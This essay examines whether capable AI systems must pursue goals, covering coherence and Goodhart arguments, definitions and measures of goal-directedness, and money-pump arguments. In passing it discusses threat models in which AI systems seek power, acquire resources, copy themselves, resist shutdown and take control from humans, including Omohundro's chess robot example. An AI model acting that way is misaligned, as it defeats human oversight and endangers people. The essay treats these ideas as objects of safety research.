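# Must capable AI systems pursue goals? Coherence arguments, Goodhart arguments and the evidence from real systems

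## The claim and the premises it rests on

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe assume that the AI will pursue goals. They describe a capable system that works towards an outcome people do not want and gets round anyone who tries to stop it, rather than a breakdown like a plane crash. Plenty of software does not pursue goals. A translation program, for example, turns one text into another without trying to affect what happens afterwards. Anyone who expects the most capable AI systems to pursue goals therefore needs to give a reason.

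One reason draws on what has succeeded so far. People found companies and build particle colliders; chess programs win games dozens of moves long. In each case something keeps hold of a target and adjusts to whatever gets in the way. Set out in steps, the inference runs:

1. The systems that achieve difficult long-term outcomes are goal-directed.
2. So bringing about such outcomes reliably, in a complex environment, requires goal-directed reasoning.
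3. So AI systems capable enough to bring them about will pursue goals.

The middle step is the *necessity claim*. *Goal-directed reasoning* means an internal process that represents an outcome, predicts the effects of actions and uses those predictions to choose actions.

The 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* defends an inference similar to this one. A *long-horizon task* is one that needs many dependent steps and recovery from unexpected obstacles, such as a large and novel engineering project. A system can reliably reach the target it began with only if it keeps returning to that target when something goes wrong. The essay's evidence is chess programs, which steer towards checkmate however the opponent moves, and human beings, who keep finding ways to eat after they have hunted a prey animal to extinction.

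The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, takes the same position. MIRI's *The Problem* uses the chess engine Stockfish as its main example. No move by the opponent stops Stockfish from playing to win, but it drops any particular plan as soon as the plan stops working.

### Its place in the case for catastrophe

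A critic of the wider argument has given a convenient map of it. Before listing the holes she saw, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the case in three parts ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

- Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
- The outcomes that such systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
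- Systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future from humans, whether quickly, through superior technology and strategy, or slowly, by accumulating resources.

The rest of the argument depends on the premise about goal-directedness, since a system with no goals has none that could conflict with ours. Grace's own research group, AI Impacts, later weakened that premise. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* claims only that "at least some" superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, which allows for the possibility that most capable AI systems have no goals.

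Grace gives three reasons for expecting goal-directed systems. First, goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, for instance commercially. Second, machine-learning training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody set out to build. Third, coherence arguments may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more. The inference from successful systems, which she does not list separately, supports the first two reasons. If long-term success requires goal-directed reasoning, customers who pay for that success are also paying for the reasoning, and training that rewards success will favour systems that reason that way.

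Coherence arguments need some vocabulary. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation it may meet. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

If an action has a one-in-four chance of producing an outcome with utility 100, and otherwise produces one with utility 0, its expected utility is 25. An expected utility maximiser would instead choose an action with a guaranteed utility of 30.

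According to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids choices that defeat its own preferences must act as if it maximised expected utility. The usual demonstration is a series of trades in which a less consistent agent pays and gains nothing. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes an agent that pays to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple.

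Goodhart-style arguments belong to the part of the outline about bad goals. They conclude that strongly optimising an imperfect target will produce a result that is bad by the standard people originally cared about. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target it stops being a good measure. The imperfect target is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson formulate the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and they assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation. The goal-directedness part of the case has to justify that kind of assumption.

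Many different goals look dangerous because each could lead a system to pursue *instrumental goals*, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, which help it achieve its other goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that many dangerous strategies serve the vast majority of final goals. Grace shows how this produces conflict between aims that look compatible. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they compete for it.

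In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) includes the pursuit of goals in his definition of the systems he is worried about. He gives a six-premise argument for catastrophe by 2070, to which he assigned a probability of about 5 per cent and, a year later, more than 10 per cent. The systems he describes outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. They also engage in *agentic planning*, meaning that they use models of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and carry the plans out.

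His central example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go to plan its moves, also qualifies, but thermostats and forest fires do not. He leaves open whether AlphaStar qualifies, because it plays the video game StarCraft with complex strategies over long stretches but may not represent the distant consequences of its moves. Writing an excellent business plan does not by itself qualify a language model, since the model may not be choosing its words to advance any objective.

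The condition is otherwise loose. An agentic planner does not need to have an explicit objective function, be usefully described as maximising expected utility, or even be a single system. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's strategic work with one program that generates plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings and a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. No single program has the goal of raising earnings within the law, but the combined system plans for it. Carlsmith still requires planning because the argument for expecting a system to seek power applies only to systems that choose means to their ends.

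### Must, tend to, or built to

People draw conclusions of different strength from the same examples. The strongest is that capable systems *must* pursue goals. MIRI comes close to this, calling goal-orientation "very close to necessary". It argues that to succeed reliably at complex long-horizon work, an AI needs both the machinery for anticipating and adapting to obstacles and the disposition to keep using it. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* makes a claim about as strong, that an AI that started to succeed at such tasks without behaving more as if it wanted things would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise". A strict "must" is easy to state, but a single clear counterexample would refute it.

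A weaker claim is that capable systems will *tend to* pursue goals. If Anyone Builds It's *Resources for Chapter 3* says that once developers make AI systems capable enough, those systems "will tend" to end up wanting things. AI Impacts similarly reads the coherence arguments as grounds for expecting some pressure towards goal-directedness in systems that already have preferences, though nobody has established how strong that pressure is. An exception or two would not refute a tendency, but a tendency can also be too weak to matter. Grace points out that we don't know how fast a given system would become more goal-directed, or how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster.

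Even if highly capable AI without goals is possible, companies may build goal-directed AI because it is profitable. MIRI gives this as a reason separate from the argument about long-horizon tasks, and adds that the leading AI companies are explicitly trying to get goal-oriented behaviour from their models. According to Grace, goal-directed systems are attractive because they also decide what work to do. A system without goals might do almost the same cognitive labour, but a person would still have to look at the objective, decide what would achieve it and ask for each piece of work.

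Carlsmith says there is an incentive to build goal-directed systems if they are the cheapest way to get a useful result, whether or not buyers want systems with goals. Similarly, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though people would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. His main reason for expecting agentic planners is their usefulness, and he says he would be substantially comforted if they turned out not to be uniquely useful. Commercial pressure may favour goal-directedness only up to a point. AI Impacts gives the example of a horse, which is at most weakly goal-directed and plausibly worth much more to its owner than a horse that zealously optimised for something.

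These conclusions have different practical consequences. If capable systems must pursue goals, a government that wants to avoid the goals has to forgo the capability. If companies build systems that pursue goals only because they are profitable, a change in prices or in the law could lead them to build something else. The economic conclusion can also rest on what companies are visibly trying to do. The claims that capable systems must pursue goals, or tend to, depend much more on the record of successful systems, which supports them only if five premises hold.

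### The five premises

1. *"Goal-directed" means the same thing in the evidence as in the conclusion.* A thermostat brings a room back to the same temperature from many starting points and despite an open window. That is a small amount of *behavioural goal-directedness*: producing the same outcome from varied beginnings and in the face of obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. But as If Anyone Builds It's *The Road to Wanting* notes, a thermostat neither predicts consequences nor searches through possible actions, so it does no goal-directed reasoning. Slides between the two senses are easy to make. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes goal-directedness as pursuing goals consistently over long periods, which is a pattern of behaviour, and matches it in a table with Carlsmith's agentic planning, which is much closer to a description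 of a process. She cautions that her claims and his are not identical, and that nobody has defined the concept well. Some definitions ask for more again: *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) mentions a strict one on which a policy must make its decisions using a utility function, or something like it, represented inside the system.

2. *A "long-term outcome" is a result that something steered towards, and not merely a distant effect.* Among his examples of intentional human control over the environment Carlsmith names the Bingham Canyon Mine, an enormous copper pit in Utah. The Grand Canyon is larger and took far longer to make, and a river cut it. Had the copper lain ten miles to the west, the miners would have dug ten miles to the west, whereas the river ran wherever slope and rock took it. If the Grand Canyon counts as a long-term outcome, the necessity claim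 is false at once. If only the mine counts, the claim is safer, but it also moves closer to being true by definition, and *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* concedes that its central point seems "almost tautological".

3. *The successful systems observed so far are goal-directed.* A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn has food in winter. Someone who reasoned from the usefulness of planning might credit the squirrel with a plan for the winter, and Carlsmith brings up squirrels for this reason, as a case where such reasoning could give the wrong answer. The animal may only be following an instinct to bury nuts. Each item on the list of successes needs the same check, and for some of them an observer who sees only the behaviour will not be able to tell.

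4. *Systems without goal-directed reasoning had a fair chance and did worse.* Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a vast stock of reflexes, of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". She expects that someone could build one that reliably tidied a house, though she would not expect it to find new routes to a tidy house or to cope well in unfamiliar circumstances. No such robot appears among the successful systems. That might be because the design fails, or because hardly anybody has tried to build it at the necessary scale, and one learns little about a runner from the list of winners if nobody entered him in the race.

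5. *The pattern carries over to more capable systems.* It would have been natural to suppose that driving a car requires a broad understanding of what is going on, since human drivers have one. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it, as Carlsmith observed, and his impression was that claims of the form "humans do this task using that capability, so AI will need it too" have a poor track record. The premise matters just as much to people who argue the other way. By 2023 some of them were pointing out that language models had turned out not to want much, and taking comfort from it. The reply in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* was that those same models also did badly at long-horizon tasks, so that their lack of apparent wants was no guide to systems that would do well at them.

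## What "goal-directed" can mean

A thermostat holds a room at one temperature and a chess engine plays towards checkmate. Whether both count as goal-directed depends on the definition. At least four are in use, and people who argue about AI risk often don't say which one they mean.

### Four senses

To be goal-directed in the *behavioural* sense, a system only has to reach the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Such a claim always applies to a particular range of starting points and obstacles, which anyone making it should specify. For example, a thermostat can keep a room warm with a window open but not during a power cut.

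The *predictive* sense comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of working out what a system will do. We can calculate from its physics, assume that each part works as designed, or take what he called the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would sensibly do given both. In this sense, a system has a goal when ascribing the goal to it predicts its behaviour more accurately, or with less effort, than physics or design would. For example, someone playing a strong chess engine can predict that they will lose by assuming the engine wants to win, even though they can't predict its next move. The prediction works whether or not anything inside the engine corresponds to that desire.

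In the *internal* sense, a system is goal-directed if it does goal-directed reasoning, which means that it represents an outcome, makes predictions, and chooses based on them. A weather model doesn't qualify because it makes predictions but no choices. The system doesn't have to succeed. A man who plans a bank robbery and is arrested was still reasoning towards a goal.

An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent whose choices can all be represented as picking the option with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function. Having a goal and planning for it is not enough to meet this definition. A shopper who drives across town to save ten pounds on a kettle, but won't make the same drive to save ten pounds on a car, has a goal and plans for it, but weighs the same saving against the same drive differently. The definition concerns choices, so a maximiser need not calculate utilities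 internally. In what follows, the utility function assigns value to results in the world. If it could assign value to the system's own movements, almost any behaviour would fit some utility function.

Researchers in AI alignment also bring expectations of their own to the word, and five of them keep coming up:

- Goals are a narrower class than utility functions. "Keep the room warm" counts as a goal. A function that gives full marks to exactly the movements a system happened to make does not.
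- Ascribing a goal helps to predict the system, and helps more as the system becomes more goal-directed.
- The system adapts when its surroundings change. Psychologists draw a similar line between goal-directed behaviour and habit, which is quick and cheap but inflexible.
- The system takes distant consequences into account.
- A system needs some minimum of competence before anyone can tell that it has a goal, but no more than that. A beginner at chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. Efficiency, meaning how directly the system moves towards its goal, should rise with goal-directedness.

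People who work on AI risk are nearly alone in requiring a goal-directed system to be far-sighted, which Dennett does not require. They add this condition because short-sighted goals give a system little reason to gather power. Grace points out that a chess player who cares mainly about the current game has no reason to gather resources for improving their chess.

### Five cases

Something can be goal-directed in one sense but not in another. The table applies the senses to a thermostat, a kitchen blender, Grace's household robot with its "if X then Y" rules, a chess engine that searches through possible moves, and a person.

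| Case | Behavioural | Predictive | Internal | Expected utility maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, within the heater's power | Barely: the wiring predicts just as well | No: it compares a reading with a setting | No |
| Blender | No: it does nothing about obstacles | No | No | No |
| Rule-based tidying robot | Yes, in the kind of house its rules cover | Yes, in that kind of house | No | No |
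| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Yes | Yes | Roughly, if legal moves are its only options |
| Person | Yes, for many goals | Yes | Yes, when not acting from habit | No, though closer than the thermostat |

The blender is included because it nearly passes the behavioural test. It reduces strawberries to pulp however they lie in the jug, so it reaches the same outcome from many starting points. But it has no way of getting round a peach stone that jams the blade. If the definition didn't mention obstacles, it would count anything with a typical effect as goal-directed.

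The tidying robot is harder to classify. Grace compares its rules to a field of arrows that show which way each part of its body should move for every arrangement of body and house. A visitor who watched it for a week would conclude that it wanted a tidy house, and would predict its behavior well until something happened that the rules did not cover.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is an essay about this mistake. Its robot runs a program that finds whatever appears blue and shoots it with a laser. Anyone who says the robot's goal is to minimise blue has to explain why it fires at a hologram. They can add an exception for holograms, but the essay compares this to overfitting a curve, because the robot is not minimising anything. The case against ascribing a goal here is that the program is short, and anyone who has read it can predict the robot's behaviour better from the program than from the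 goal. If the program had a billion rules, the goal might be the best predictor available, and the robot would then count as goal-directed in the predictive sense even though nothing in it plans.

### Pseudo-agents

Grace calls machines that push towards particular goals without maximising utility *pseudo-agents*. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system, people included, is at best a pseudo-agent. She places them on something like a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm and then one that also works the windows. A system much further along takes every well-priced opportunity to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading the house, buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. She doubts that a single spectrum is the right picture, because a system's tendency to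 make itself more consistent may vary separately from how consistently it judges its options now.

*Weak* pseudo-agents, such as the tidying robot, make some outcome much more likely, but they resemble maximisers even less than people do. Grace sees no pressure on the robot to become more consistent, because none of its reflexes leads it to think about improving itself.

Grace argues, correctly, that a system can be inclined towards some outcome O without having an interest in everything that would help bring O about. "This system tends to bring about O in a range of circumstances" does not entail "this system will take any effective opportunity to bring about O". The second claim follows only if the system also judges every option it meets by what that option would do for O. A maximiser does this by definition. A thermostat only switches the heater in response to a temperature reading, even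 when a window is open and shutting it would do more for the temperature than running the heater all afternoon.

Grace extends the point to systems that plan. She describes a possible future in which some AI systems work to make Walmart as profitable as they can. They think about comparative advantage and forecast how the business will develop, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their makers produced systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable.

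That is harder to accept than the thermostat. A planner that is good at finding routes to profit will sometimes find routes its makers would hate, and something has to make it reject them every time. Grace suggests that a learned pattern of behaviour could do this. That is possible, since most ambitious executives behave this way. But her argument shows only that a system can plan without maximising relentlessly, and it leaves open how reliably any given system would avoid relentless maximising.

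She also gives an economic reason to expect pseudo-agents. If near-maximisers tend to produce damaging side effects whenever their goals are slightly off, buyers will want less agentic systems. Employers, she notes, often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She calls this minor evidence and concedes that the market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the side effects would fall on people other than the buyers.

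### Three ways of measuring it

The predictive sense is the easiest to quantify. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Roughly, MEG is how much better one predicts a system's decisions by assuming the system pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

A mouse may want cheese and be bad at getting it, so comparing the mouse only with a perfect cheese-seeker would be unfair. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a whole family of model cheese-seekers. For each level of success that is attainable, they take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible (*entropy* is a measure of randomness). They then keep whichever member of the family predicts the real mouse best. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, with $\Pi_U$ as the family of models:

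$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever directly influences a decision, such as what the mouse can see, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm is high when the model gives a high probability to what the system does. The second logarithm is the score of a random guess.

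Suppose the mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it has utility −1. Each model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable cheese-seeker. The best-predicting model has $\beta=\log 2$, which makes this probability exactly 0.8. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx-0.50$. A coin toss scores $\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random gets 0.

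A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that a performance came about by accident, and they say that one could attach a minus sign if one preferred. In a small simulated grid with a cliff, they enlarged the target area from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The scores for pursuing the official target fell as the target grew, because success at an easy task is more likely to be accidental and so is weak evidence of trying. If the goal is unknown, one can run the calculation over a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score.

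MEG has three limitations. It uses only behaviour, so a rule-based robot and a planner that move identically in the same situations get the same score. The score also depends on which variables the investigator considers. If a system is steering towards something nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low, whereas every deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it outputs would not reveal much. Finally, the measure covers only the conditions in which the system was observed. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a single different step at the start takes them into different parts of the environment.

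One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate states, it will appear at least as directed towards those states as towards the outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal for next week by watching what happens tomorrow. But this doesn't show whether the system wants tomorrow's state for its own sake or as a means, which is the main question for anyone worried about instrumental goals.

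Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They compare ways in which a policy could have arisen: picking a policy at random, picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, or doing the same with a *sparse* reward function that pays out in only a few situations. Sparse rewards should favour policies that look far ahead. Goal-directedness is then a ratio of probabilities, for example

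$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{solved for a random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{picked at random})}$$

If the two origins are equally likely beforehand, this equals $p/(1-p)$ by Bayes' rule, where $p$ is the probability that the policy came from solving for a reward. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate $p$. If the classifier estimates $p$ at 0.8, the policy's goal-directedness is 4.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, found optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose to stay in its current state. Policies that their classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in place less often and kept more states within reach, which earlier theoretical work had associated with seeking power. They also extended the method to a language model, where the classifier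 learned to distinguish training on every token of a text from training on one random token.

A high ratio shows that a policy resembles policies made by optimising a reward. It doesn't show whether the system represents any goal, because a hand-written list of rules with the same features would get an equally high ratio. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed ground truth to test the classifier against. In the language-model case, the classifier detects a difference in training, and sparse training signals are linked to goals only by analogy.

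Both measures reward success, and a system can fail because it lacks either the skill or the inclination. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by comparing what a system achieves with what its abilities would allow:

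$$GD=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use of abilities}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R$ is the score on the task. The measure is 0 for a system that acts at random and 1 for a system that does the task as well as it can, even if that is badly.

The tasks involve stacking simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, but each measurement of a block is noisy, so it ought to measure several times. Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured just as carefully during the building task. If random pairs average 15 centimetres, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17, and its actual towers average 16, then its goal-directedness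 is 0.5. Low scores were common, largely because models took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task.

The method assumes that the model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the estimate of its abilities will be too low and its score too high. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and such a model could score badly on careful measuring while consistently pursuing brevity. The score doesn't measure planning either, since a set of reflexes that worked as well in the whole task as in its parts would get full marks.

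### Is there anything there to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its internal states. In their view, a score indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and other models might fit it equally well.

Their main objection to behavioural measures is that the same behaviour fits many different goals. A mouse heading for some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and we may not know whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Adding a further condition to any proposed goal can produce a slightly different one that fits everything observed so far. A second mouse makes the problem harder. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether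 the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be reasoning about the second in the same way. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable, so researchers usually assume that the agents don't influence each other.

They argue that looking inside a system does not help, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might represent its target only as something yellow and still be directed towards cheese. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, which they read as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If that reading is right, an animal's success is weaker evidence of goal-directed reasoning than it appears, which matters for the necessity claim.

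Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. A network that sorts points into two groups is not pursuing anything, and researchers who probe for goals usually examine *activations*, the values a network computes while it handles a particular input. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifier may have been the wrong kind.

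The best reply so far grants that behaviour is not enough and also examines the system's internals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes towards a goal square. They rotated and mirrored the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in how well the model navigated. They also added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Tests like these can distinguish between some similar goals, since a system that was merely drifting towards one corner would have failed when the maze was rotated.

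Arghal and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers used to read particular information out of activations. The probes recovered a coarse map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, as well as several planned steps. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A step that is wrong in the real maze may be sensible on the model's map, in which case the model had a false belief rather than no goal. Behaviour alone can't distinguish between the two.

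A sceptic can still object that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* therefore proposes tests based on intervention, to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. The obvious test would be to change the stored goal, leave everything else alone and see whether the behaviour changes to match. This is a good test of whether a goal representation affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that a system plans, because a thermostat passes it when someone turns the dial.

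Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of observations picks out a single goal, but this is less damaging than they suggest. We can predict that a mouse will go round a wall without knowing whether it wants cheddar in particular. They also say they are open to treating the measures as practical tools whose assumptions are stated openly. The serious worry is that goals that fitted past behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in new situations.

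### The sense the risk argument needs

The argument for catastrophe concerns systems in new situations, with options that nothing before them had. Grace holds that utility maximisation is the sense of goal-directedness that makes a large class of goals deadly, because a maximiser has a reason to control anything that would help it increase its utility. Carlsmith requires only planning. On both accounts, behavioural goal-directedness is not enough. A system that seeks resources or resists shutdown as a means, in circumstances none of its rules anticipated, has to work out that doing so would help. The argument therefore requires at least the internal sense of goal-directedness, along with a goal that reaches far enough ahead and a system that applies it consistently enough to act on dangerous opportunities as well as harmless ones.

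Observers usually establish much less. They see a system succeed despite obstacles, which supports the behavioural sense over the range of situations they observed. If ascribing a goal also helped them predict what the system did, that supports the predictive sense over the same range. Sometimes there is direct evidence of planning. Anyone can read the search procedure in an open-source chess engine, and the maze experiment recovered part of a plan. For most of the successes people cite, though, inferring planning depends on judging that no set of reflexes could have handled so much variety. Inferring maximising from planning requires a different kind of evidence, about whether the system took the opportunities it noticed.

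## Does avoiding exploitation require maximising expected utility?

Coherence arguments, if they work, let us predict that a capable system will maximise expected utility without watching which opportunities it takes.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on one design, which he took from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In a talk the same year, published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he said that these systems would all remove the irrationalities that left them open to loss or death and end up as rational economic agents, whether they began as neural networks, theorem-provers or programs produced by simulated evolution. Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without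 regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument further. He holds that many theorems, proved from different starting points, all lead to expected utility, and that no rival theory has comparable support. His version relies on the idea of a *dominated strategy*, a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In outline:

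1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility.

### Three pennies

The opening premise usually rests on *money pumps*, like the earlier swaps of apple, quince and pear. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a penny to swap any item for one it prefers. Starting with C, it pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again but is three pennies poorer, and nothing in its preferences rules out repeating the trades.

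This works only on an agent that considers each offer without looking ahead. An agent that knows all three offers are coming, and that refusing one ends the series, can reason backwards. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with C, three pennies down. It would rather stop at B, one penny down, so it accepts the first swap and refuses the second. It has then paid a penny for something it prefers to what it had.

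Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has defended money-pump arguments at book length, gets round this with a different series. The agent now starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

- The exploiter first offers to go away for a penny.
- If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B in exchange for A.
- If the agent refuses again, the exploiter offers C in exchange for A.

Looking ahead doesn't save the agent from exploitation. It knows that it would accept C at the end, so when B is on offer, its real choice is between B and C, and it would take B. Its real choice at the start is therefore between B and A minus a penny. It prefers A, even at that price, so it pays. Refusing every offer would have left it with A for free, but the agent correctly predicts that it wouldn't refuse every offer.

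### The four axioms

An agent can fail to maximise expected utility without having cyclic preferences. The full requirements come from a theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern about preferences over *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write $X\succ Y$ if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, and $X\succeq Y$ if it likes $X$ at least as much. The theorem has four axioms:

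- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, $X\succeq Y$ or $Y\succeq X$. The agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If $X\succeq Y$ and $Y\succeq Z$, then $X\succeq Z$. Someone might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because they can't taste the difference, yet prefer three lumps to one. Their preferences aren't transitive, although they contain no cycle like the one above.
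- *Independence.* If $X\succ Y$, then $pX+(1-p)Z\succ pY+(1-p)Z$ for any $Z$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both lotteries leaves the preference alone.
- *Continuity.* If $X\succ Y\succ Z$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pX+(1-p)Z\succ Y\succ qX+(1-q)Z$. Someone violates this if they prefer two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

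We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The theorem isn't about trades, losses or dominated strategies, so anyone who uses it to predict how capable agents behave must also argue that violating each axiom leaves the agent worse off.

Gustafsson has an ingenious money pump for independence. Someone might prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They might also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they could get nothing either way. Many people would find both preferences reasonable, but together they violate independence.

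Suppose this person holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of entering them in a coin toss for $3 million, which gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. They know that if the ticket wins, someone will offer them $1 million in place of the coin toss, and that they will accept. So they effectively hold a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the original lottery. They therefore pay a penny now to prevent the offer, though they could have kept the original lottery for free by turning the offer down.

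### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for the first premise of the coherence argument and concluded that none of them states that premise.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Which preferences we can represent as maximising expected utility | It doesn't concern dominated strategies |
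| Dutch book arguments | Which degrees of belief leave an agent open to bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs and not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | When degrees of belief behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | Which policies no other policy dominates | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding dominated strategies requires maximising expected utility, but it applies only to agents that already have complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro's 2007 paper set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern result from the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley finds that it left out completeness, and as a result treated a lack of cycles as if it were transitivity. It also left out continuity.

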